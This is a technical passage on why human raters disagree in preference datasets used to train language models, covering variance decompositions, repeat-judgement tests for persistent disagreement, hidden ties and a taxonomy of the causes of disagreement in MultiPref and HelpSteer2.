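The two-part calculation shows what more votes can do for the pair on which raters split 60 to 40 per cent. Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $a$ votes for A and $b$ votes for B, with $n = a + b$, the standard deviation of the estimated share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{(n+2)^2(n+3)}}$$

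With a uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of the share of raters who prefer A is about 0.14 after 6 of 10 votes for A and about 0.015 after 600 of 1,000. The uncertainty about the next vote hardly changes. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of one vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and collecting more votes from the same pool will not reduce it.

Now suppose the pool consists of two equal groups. Raters in the first group want brevity and choose A, the shorter response, 95 per cent of the time. Raters in the second group choose A 25 per cent of the time. The overall share is still (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.6, so the votes look the same as before.

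The law of total variance gives the amount of uncertainty that the developer could remove by finding out each rater's group. Let $Y$ be the vote, $G$ the rater's group and $p_G$ the share of that group choosing A. The distance of a vote from the overall share has two components:

$$Y - 0.6 = (Y - p_G) + (p_G - 0.6)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over all raters gives the variance of the vote on the left. On the right, the product of the two components averages to zero, because within each group the votes lie above and below $p_G$ in equal measure. This leaves

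$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{0.24} = \underbrace{E[p_G(1-p_G)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_G)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The variance within the brevity group is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and within the other group it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Their average is 0.1175. Each group's share lies 0.35 from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.35² = 0.1225. Knowing the group therefore removes 0.1225 of the total variance of 0.24, or just over half. Measured by entropy instead, it removes 0.42 of 0.97 bits.

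This equation has the same form as the variance version of the aleatoric–epistemic split, with the group $G$ in place of the parameters $\theta$. But the parameters are the same for every vote, so a developer can learn them by collecting more votes, whereas the group can differ from rater to rater. Even if a developer learned from past votes that there are two groups and how each behaves, the variance for an unidentified rater would still be 0.24. Baan and colleagues make this distinction for context in general. A modeller can use a hidden variable to decompose the uncertainty, but has to observe the variable to reduce it. The information therefore helps only if it is available at the time of prediction, as when a chatbot has already learned a user's taste but not when it is answering a stranger.

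For the same reason, the 0.1225 is not mechanism-reducible uncertainty in Young's sense. Young keeps the prediction task fixed and changes the source of the data, whereas recording the group changes the task from predicting any rater's vote to predicting the vote of a rater from a known group. A developer who cannot record the group has to treat the 0.1225 as aleatoric. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen described this kind of dependence on the model.

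More information about raters also has a drawback. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. Suppose the first ten votes came equally from the two groups, and A was chosen by all five brevity raters and one of the five other raters. Starting again from a uniform prior for each share, knowing the group lowers the average total variance from 0.243 to 0.163, but raises the epistemic part from 0.019 to 0.020 because each share is now estimated from only five votes. The increase is trivial here, but it would not be with fifty groups and the same ten votes.

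The reduction is also an average, and Gruber and colleagues warn that the variance can increase for some values of the new variable. If one group chose A 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the overall share would still be 0.6, but the variance would fall to 0.21 for the first group and rise to 0.25 for the second. The developer would learn that the second group is harder to predict than the pooled votes suggested. Gruber and colleagues give the example of the rater's identity, which can affect the variance in this way even if it does not change the average label, because some raters are more reliable than others.

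Group membership leaves 0.1175 of the variance unexplained, and knowing which individual is voting might remove more. If a quarter of the raters in the second group always choose A and the rest always choose B, knowing the individual would remove all of that group's variance, but it would remove none if every member chooses A one time in four. With one vote per rater, both cases would produce the same data, so the developer would have to ask the same people again to tell them apart.

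### What each step can reduce

Information about raters can be used to sort existing votes into groups without changing them, so the average variance within the groups cannot exceed the original variance. Context, instructions and discussion change how people vote, so they can increase the variance. For example, a new fact about a response could split a nearly unanimous panel. A developer therefore has to test whether these steps bring raters closer together.

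Asking raters a different question can also reduce disagreement. Suppose the developer tells everyone to prefer the shorter response, and everyone then votes like the brevity group. The variance falls from 0.24 to 0.0475, a larger reduction than the developer would get from recording the groups. But the labels now measure how well raters apply a rule about length, and the developer has no record of what half of them prefer. This may be acceptable if the developer has already decided on a policy for everybody, but it would be a mistake if the purpose was to learn what users want.

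The table lists what each step could reduce and what would remain, with figures from the 60/40 example where they apply.

| Step | What it can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More raters from the same pool | Uncertainty about the share choosing A (standard deviation 0.14 after 10 votes, 0.015 after 1,000) | The variance of a single vote, 0.24 |
| The same rater again | Uncertainty about that rater's usual choice, by averaging out rater inconsistency | Persistent disagreement between raters |
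| Rater information | Variance between groups, 0.1225 in the two-group example | Variance within groups, 0.1175 on average |
| More context | Disagreement due to missing facts or an ambiguous prompt | Differences of taste among raters with the same facts |
| Clearer instructions | Disagreement about which qualities to judge and how to use the scale | Disagreement on points that the instructions leave open |
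| Discussion | Disagreement due to an error or a reading of the prompt that one rater can point out to another | Settled tastes, and errors that nobody in the group noticed |

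## Telling stable disagreement from inconsistency and hidden ties

Anonymous forced choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency and hidden ties, so a developer has to ask raters for more information. Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly which combinations of the three are consistent with the votes, and which further questions would separate them.

### Three quantities behind a vote

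The model allows three responses to a preference pair: prefer A (+1), prefer B (−1), or give a non-binary response (0), such as a tie, an abstention or a judgement that A and B are incomparable. Each rater has a type $z$, which covers everything about them that stays the same between occasions, including their values, their tastes and how they usually read instructions. A rater can still answer differently on different days, so the model gives each type an average response $m(z)$, between −1 and +1, and a probability $a(z)$ of a non-binary response.

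Three quantities then describe the whole pool of raters:

$$\mu = E[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = E[a(Z)]$$

The average preference $\mu$ is +1 if everyone always prefers A and −1 if everyone always prefers B. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance across types of the average response $m(z)$. It excludes rater inconsistency, because variation in one rater's responses averages out in $m(z)$. The non-binary share $\alpha$ is the proportion of responses that favour neither A nor B.

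In the earlier example of two equal groups, the average response is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 among the raters who want brevity and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 among the others. The average preference is 0.2, and each group's average is 0.7 away from it, so $\tau$ is 0.7² = 0.49. This is four times the variance between groups in the earlier calculation, because a vote for B now counts as −1 instead of 0. The example has no ties, so $\alpha$ is zero.

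In the model, a rater with a non-binary response picks A or B with equal probability when the form has no tie option. The chance that a randomly drawn rater votes for A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which is 0.6 for the two groups. This expression doesn't include $\tau$ or $\alpha$, so with a very large anonymous panel we can estimate $\mu$ precisely, but many values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ would fit the same votes.

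### Three explanations of a 50/50 vote

Suppose a panel splits evenly between A and B. Perhaps every rater has a preference each time they are asked, but it changes at random. Perhaps half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B. Or perhaps no rater ever has a preference, and they all click at random because they have to choose one.

| | Random preferences | Fixed opposite preferences | Hidden ties |
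|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference, $\mu$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement, $\tau$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary share, $\alpha$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes for A on a forced choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who switch when asked again | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Raters who abstain when they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Forced choices from anonymous raters look the same whether they come from stable disagreement, inconsistency or hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the votes to decide between two of these cases has error rates that add up to at least one, so it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two.

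For other splits, the possible values lie within two limits:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

A rater who gives a non-binary response on a share $a$ of occasions can favour A or B only on the rest, so $|m|$ cannot exceed $1-a$. Averaging over raters gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $|m|$ is at most 1, $m^2$ cannot exceed $1-a$ either, so the average of $m^2$ is at most $1-\alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ from that average gives the variance $\tau$, and subtracting it from the bound gives the other limit.

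Every combination within the limits can occur. $\tau$ is zero when all raters in a pool have the same tendencies, and it is as large as possible when every rater firmly supports A, firmly supports B or never has a preference. Mixing these two pools in different proportions produces every value in between.

For a 60/40 vote, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $0.96-\alpha$. One extreme is the earlier case in which 20 per cent of raters definitely prefer A and 80 per cent see no difference, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a $\tau$ of 0.16. This case shows that persistent disagreement, or a positive $\tau$, does not prove that there are two opposed camps. Nobody prefers B, but the raters who have a preference differ permanently from those who have none.

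### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can measure $\tau$ by showing some raters the same pair twice. If any two answers $U$ and $V$ are each scored +1 or −1, their product is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so they differ with probability $(1-E[UV])/2$.

If the answers come from two raters drawn independently, the average of the product is $\mu \times \mu = \mu^2$. If both come from one rater, the average of the product for that rater is $m(z)^2$. Over all raters this averages to $\mu^2+\tau$, because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The two rates of disagreement are therefore

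$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the two-group example, two different raters disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A rater who wants brevity gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and a rater from the other group does so with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The average of these two probabilities is 0.235, which is 0.245 below 0.48. This gap is half of $\tau$, so $\tau$ is 0.49, as before.

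In the earlier variant, a quarter of the second group always choose A and the rest always choose B, so these raters never contradict themselves. The average rate of self-disagreement falls to 0.0475 and $\tau$ rises to 0.865, so we can use repeats to distinguish the variant from the original example.

The rule also holds for averages over many pairs, because it involves only a subtraction. If different raters disagree with each other on 30 per cent of the pairs in a dataset, and raters disagree with themselves on 20 per cent of the same pairs, the average $\tau$ is 0.2. A developer can therefore estimate how much persistent disagreement a dataset contains without measuring it accurately for any single pair.

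### Letting raters abstain

Repeating a comparison cannot distinguish hidden ties from inconsistency, because a rater who chooses at random when the form has no tie option will switch answers as often as one whose preference changes at random. In the two-group example, a developer who had only forced choices and repeated comparisons could rule out non-binary shares above 0.47 but not lower ones.

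An option to abstain lets the developer measure $\alpha$ and $\mu$ directly, since $\alpha$ is the share of raters who abstain and $\mu$ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. The developer still learns little about persistence from abstentions. If 60 per cent choose A, 40 per cent choose B and nobody abstains, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. The developer needs both repeats and an abstention option to find all three quantities.

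Saravanan and colleagues point out that when one button covers every kind of non-binary answer, $\alpha$ combines ties, refusals and judgements that the responses are incomparable, so a developer who wants to separate them has to offer separate options. The result also depends on the assumption that raters abstain exactly when they have no preference. Some might abstain to save effort, and others might pick a side to avoid seeming indecisive.

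### What the rule assumes and how much data it needs

The rule for $\tau$ assumes that a rater's type stays the same between the two occasions and that, given the type, the two answers are independent. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are. If raters in the two-group example copied their earlier answer half the time, their measured self-disagreement would fall from 0.235 to 0.1175, and the estimate of $\tau$ would rise from 0.49 to 0.725. Raters who learn something or become tired between sessions would usually make the estimate too low. A longer wait makes raters less likely to remember their first answers but gives them more time to change their minds.

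Assuming that raters break hidden ties with a fair coin understates the problems with forced choice. If raters who see no difference tend to click the first response, a panel with no preferences could vote 60 to 40 for it, and even the estimate of $\mu$ would be wrong.

Saravanan and colleagues also ask how much data a developer would need to choose a course of action for each pair. Their rule sets a threshold for $\alpha$ and another for $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is above its threshold, the developer should ask the raters more or abstain from using the pair. If only $\tau$ is above its threshold, the developer should personalise, and if both are below, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold, $Q$ the number of pairs and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly for at least one of them. For each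 pair, it is enough to have

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{anonymous}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

Here $n_{\text{repeat}}$ is the number of raters who answer twice, $n_{\text{anonymous}}$ is the number of ordinary votes, and $n_{\text{abstain}}$ is the number of votes on a form with an abstention option. With thresholds of 0.15 and a true value of 0.02, $\Gamma$ is 0.13. For a single pair and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formulas require about 9,100 raters who answer twice, 36,300 ordinary votes and 570 votes with an abstention option. By comparison, HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five raters per pair.

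These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a rougher estimate needs far fewer raters. If the developer already knows $\mu$ well, 64 raters who answer twice would estimate $\tau$ in the two-group example with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The simplest estimator is also too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n_{\text{anonymous}}$ on average, which is a problem for small panels. This bias is 0.19 with five ordinary votes, though Saravanan and colleagues also give a corrected version. For most preference datasets, the method is realistic only for estimating averages over many pairs.

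Saravanan and colleagues ran their tests on artificial votes generated from the populations used in their proofs, not on votes from human raters. Each pair had 512 ordinary votes and between 2 and 64 repeats and abstention-enabled votes. The ordinary votes were matched across three situations that called for different actions, and a rule that used only those votes did about as well as guessing. Adding only repeats let the rule identify pairs with high persistent disagreement but not those with many hidden ties, and adding only abstentions did the reverse. The rule reliably chose the right action only when it had both. These results confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether real raters satisfy those assumptions.

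### What anonymous choices leave out of a reward

Missing rater information also affects the scores a developer derives from the votes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider users of several types, each with its own reward for every response. They argue that a developer who must serve everyone with one model should maximise the average reward across users, but show that nobody can learn this average from anonymous comparisons.

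Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 vote for A means that A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's if all raters are alike. The two-group example produces the same vote, but A leads by 2.94 among the raters who want brevity and trails by 1.10 among the others, so its average lead is 0.92. B can even have the higher average reward. If three quarters of raters choose A 79.9 per cent of the time and one quarter choose it only 0.3 per cent of the time, the vote is still 60/40 for A, but the smaller group dislikes A so strongly that B's average reward is 0.42 higher.

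Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average reward. But direct preference optimisation, a common method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, would rank it highest because it wins slightly more of its comparisons.

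Even limited information about raters helps. Shirali and colleagues design an approximate correction that needs only a second comparison labelled by the same user. If every type of user labels every comparison, direct training can find the best policy given enough data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that any direct method with this guarantee must ignore the comparisons on which types disagree. A developer who wants to learn from those disagreements would have to train individual reward models instead, which takes more computing and storage.

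Their average also assumes that each user has a reward for every response. A rater who tossed a coin because the form required an answer may have no such reward.

### Whether an answer reflects a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

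- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a different wording or context may produce a different answer.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misread it.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the rater's values or tastes, although these may not be fully settled.

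The recommended treatments are to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, to improve how the task elicits constructed preferences, and to repair the task or screen the raters where there are artifacts. Only genuine preferences call for methods that represent a variety of views.

The categories come from research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to measure. Later experiments showed that people may choose one option but rate the other higher, and that they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question,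 especially when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

A constructed preference can pass a simple repeat test. If the wording of a prompt leads a rater to focus on safety, the same wording may do so again three days later, and the result would count as persistent under the rule for $\tau$. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose varying the wording and the order of the responses as well as repeating items. They also suggest comparing a rater's answers across items that involve the same value.

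### Repeated judgements in two datasets

Most preference datasets rarely ask the same person to judge the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM because some of its raters had by chance judged near-identical exchanges more than once. They found 683 such pairs of judgements and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs. Both figures can be true only if raters with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

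Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the 44 of 136 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and language model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by an average of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they took as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified this as a constructed preference because the rater might have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A response that merely repeated the user's prompt received 47 and 1, and the higher score suggested that the rater had not read it.

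The 44 cases illustrate the categories, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common each category is or how often raters give the same score twice. The classification also depended on the coders' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They coded all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18. The coding rules made this pattern likely from the start, although Ghafouri and colleagues take it as support for their categories. The rater who gave three scores to a greeting may have had no preference, or may have compared it with better or worse alternatives each time.

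PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings by 100 raters. In 240 of these, or 36 per cent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should produce many of these differences.

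The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are better evidence. Among 281 pairs of ratings, 71 per cent differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5 per cent by 16 to 30, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For the four pairs that differed in harm, 8 per cent of the rating pairs went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points. Large reversals are therefore a minority, but too frequent to ignore when a label depends on three to five people.

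Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the results, because inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompts. A critic might also respond that a richer statistical model, with a noise level for each rater, could absorb the inconsistency. They agree that if a rater chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable, but they object that the same noise term would also have to cover people with no preference and people who were responding to the wording.

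### Removing inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between inconsistency and a rater's average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistency therefore came with a systematic difference in ratings, which a larger panel would not cancel out.

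Some verdicts would change even if a developer removed raters at random, because a close majority can flip when fewer raters vote. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points, if both halves had rated the same prompts.

The correlation does not show that the consistent raters were right. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to vary by 15 points, whereas one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. A filter for consistency could therefore favour people who rate nearly everything as harmful over people who make finer distinctions. Careless answers could also produce the correlation, since random scores average about 50 and would pull down the ratings of harmful prompts. A developer who removes inconsistent raters could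 be removing careless answers, a more permissive view of harm, or both.

The two-group example shows how filtering out inconsistent raters could remove a real view. The raters who want brevity contradict themselves 9.5 per cent of the time, and the others 37.5 per cent. A filter that removed the less consistent half would leave only the brevity raters, and a 60/40 vote for A would become 95/5, even though the removed raters prefer B three times out of four. Giving inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them reduces the distortion. If each rater's weight is the probability of giving the same answer twice, the share for A becomes 66 per cent.

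Averaging each person's repeated answers would be safer than removing people, because it would reduce the noise and keep the less consistent group's view. If each rater in that group judged the pair five times, most of a rater's five answers would favour B in about 90 per cent of cases. Raters with no preference would split their answers more evenly and so have less influence on the result.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter probably did not remove one recognisable social group. It may still have removed people with an unusual view of harm, since they need not have an unusual background. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model. To find out, a developer would have to test the model against repeated judgements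 from all the raters, including those the filter removed, because a test against only the remaining raters would favour the filter.

### Strong and slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store information about their users, tests more directly whether preferences last. Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a language model had written one response with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Participants could rate one response as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same.

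Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68 per cent). They did so for 34 of the 46 pairs (74 per cent) where they had originally found one response much better, and for 17 of the 29 pairs (59 per cent) where their original preference was slight.

If each person had a usual favourite and departed from it at random, 68 per cent agreement would mean choosing the favourite about 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same calculation gives 85 per cent for strong preferences and 71 per cent for slight ones. These figures may be too low, because changing from a preference to a tie also counted as inconsistent. Under this assumption, a slight preference still carries some information, but a single label is a poor guide to what the person usually prefers.

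The difference of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain. With so few comparisons, it could easily arise by chance, and answers from the same ten people are not fully independent. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which left 291 pairs. A developer who did the same would get more reliable labels but would lose the pairs on which people have only mild preferences. The developer could instead keep the slight preferences and give them less weight.

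The 32 per cent of cases in which participants did not choose the same response cannot be used directly in the rule for $\tau$. Each participant judged pairs based on their own queries and memories, so the study did not measure how often different people disagree on the same pair. The figure also combines reversals with changes to a tie. A study of persistent disagreement would need several people to judge the same pairs and some of them to judge those pairs again.

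### Steady answers to different questions

Even perfectly consistent raters may be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can still give the same answer every time. Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning the same item measures different things in different people.

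This disagreement would persist across repeats, and Saravanan and colleagues explicitly include stable differences in interpretation in $\tau$. Missed errors can also cause persistent disagreement, because a rater who lacks the mathematics to notice an error the first time will probably miss it again. Repeats and abstentions can identify near-indifference, one of the four explanations of a 60/40 vote described at the start. They cannot separate the other three, because a missed error, an ambiguous prompt and a difference of taste can all produce the same $\tau$. A high $\tau$ alone is therefore a poor reason to personalise, and it does not show that the disagreement is irreducible.

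Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding differences in interpretation. One is differential item functioning, a statistical check used for exams and surveys. It compares people from different groups who give similar answers to related questions and looks for items on which their answers still differ. Such an item may mean something different to each group. They also recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria. In the two-group example, a developer could ask the raters what they took "better" to mean. If one group was judging how quickly a response could be read and the other how complete it was, the developer could specify one meaning and have both groups compare the responses again.

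## Why raters disagree about model responses

To find out why a vote split, researchers can read the responses, ask the raters for their reasons, or change the task and check whether the same pairs of responses still divide raters. The most detailed study of preference data, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on reading the responses.

### How often votes split

Zhang and colleagues counted split votes in the individual labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. They could choose either response or a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

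A pair of responses counts as diverging here if the raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. Diverging pairs make up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2, or about 31 per cent of the two datasets together. In some of these pairs, the raters were sharply opposed, with at least one significant preference on each side. This happened in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, even though HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of diverging pairs overall.

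The size of the panel affects these percentages, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. Suppose each rater independently has a 90 per cent chance of picking the more popular response in every pair. Three raters would then split on 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27 per cent of pairs, and four raters on 34 per cent. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that a panel can split on a third of pairs even if no pair is especially contentious.

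MultiPref's raters were 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific, while HelpSteer2's were about 1,000 people in the United States recruited by the data-labelling company Scale AI. A company's training may affect how strongly its raters state their preferences. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the combined labels from Scale AI's raters mostly showed firm preferences, whereas those from a second company, Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

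### What readers found in the divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories across four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. The last column lists the step most likely to settle the disagreement or make it predictable, and is not part of their taxonomy.

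| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Most useful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Clearer prompt |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% | Knowledge of the user |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% | Knowledge of the user |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Knowledge of the user |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% | Knowledge of the user |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% | Policy decision |
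| Refusals: capabilities | 4% | 4% | Fact check |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Policy decision |
| Refusals: two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Policy decision |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Fact check |

The request to pretend to be a database server is underspecified, and the faulty algorithm for finding a generator is an error. The long and short answers about necklaces differ in style, but other differences of style are subtler. When a user asked how the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu differ, raters disagreed about whether a numbered list or headings made the better layout. Another user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and raters preferred different verses.

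Raters disagreed about whether a model should refuse. For example, when a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. Raters also disagreed about how a model should refuse. When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that any group can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and told the user that the premise was wrong.

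The mix of causes depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to study harmlessness, which probably explains why refusals cause far more of its disagreements than they do in HelpSteer2.

### What would remove each cause

A clearer prompt would reduce disagreement on about a fifth of the diverging pairs, because raters would be judging the same task. The developer would still not know how a model should respond when a real user sends the ambiguous version.

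Knowing more about the user would make disagreements about style easier to predict, but it wouldn't end them. Sometimes the prompt already contains enough information about the user. For example, one user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant. This wording suggests a beginner, but raters still disagreed about how technical the explanation should be. Instructions to consider the user's likely background might have settled this case.

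Disagreements about refusals often need a policy decision. For example, a user asked for ideas for a video game in which the players overthrow the US government. One response was a refusal and the other offered help. Raters could know everything about the user and still disagree about what a model should do, so the developer has to choose a rule. The raters can then apply it consistently, even if some of them dislike it.

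Refusals that cite a lack of ability are closer to errors. For example, when a user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", one response claimed that nobody could evaluate the expression. The obvious reading gives 27 − 7 = 20, so a fact check would be more useful than a policy on refusals.

A fact check may not end a disagreement about errors, because raters can notice the same mistake and differ about how much it matters. Developers can write a rule for this too. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference include an example in which a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer the first response because the user had asked about the winner.

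Many pairs need more than one of these steps. The percentages for each dataset add up to about 160, partly because Zhang and colleagues seem to have labelled most refusals twice, once for the reason and once for the form. Counting each refusal only once still gives an average of about 1.4 causes per pair in MultiPref and 1.6 in HelpSteer2. If the longer of two responses contains an error, correcting the error may leave the raters divided over length. The percentages therefore show how often each cause is present, but not how many disagreements each step would remove.

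### Whether most disagreement is something other than error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements.

Their conclusion belongs to a research tradition that treats disagreement as information. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that older methods, such as Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, assume that each item has one true label, which raters report with some noise. Aroyo and Welty challenged this assumption in a 2015 article on the "myths" of human annotation, and in 2022 Plank introduced the term human label variation for disagreement that is legitimate rather than a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces this change and gives an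 example from a task that researchers once considered objective. A hundred raters read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 said the statement leaves it open, and one said the two contradict each other. The answer depends on how closely a reader connects electronics with technological advances in general.

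Xu and colleagues define annotation errors as labels that raters give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a fault in the interface. They cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that such errors account for fewer than 25 per cent of disagreements in preference data. But the taxonomy's error category, with its figures of 14 and 24 per cent, covers errors in the responses rather than mistakes by raters. A rater who marks a response down for a false statement has made no mistake, and nothing in either response would show that a rater had clicked the wrong button. Raters' own mistakes could therefore cause less than 14 per cent of disagreements or more than 24 per cent.

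Readers also cannot detect rater inconsistency from the responses alone, and such inconsistency was common in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If one response is long and the other short, a reader may attribute a rater's random change of mind to verbosity. Two language models rarely write answers of the same length and layout, so a reader looking for a cause will usually find one. One test would be to mix in pairs on which raters had agreed, without telling the readers which they were. If readers found differences in length and format just as often in those pairs, the taxonomy would describe how responses differ but not explain why raters disagree.

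The readers agreed only moderately. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for listing exactly the same causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that here counted overlapping lists as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. The sample is also small. Even if the 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs with errors is a share of all 150 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 31 per cent.

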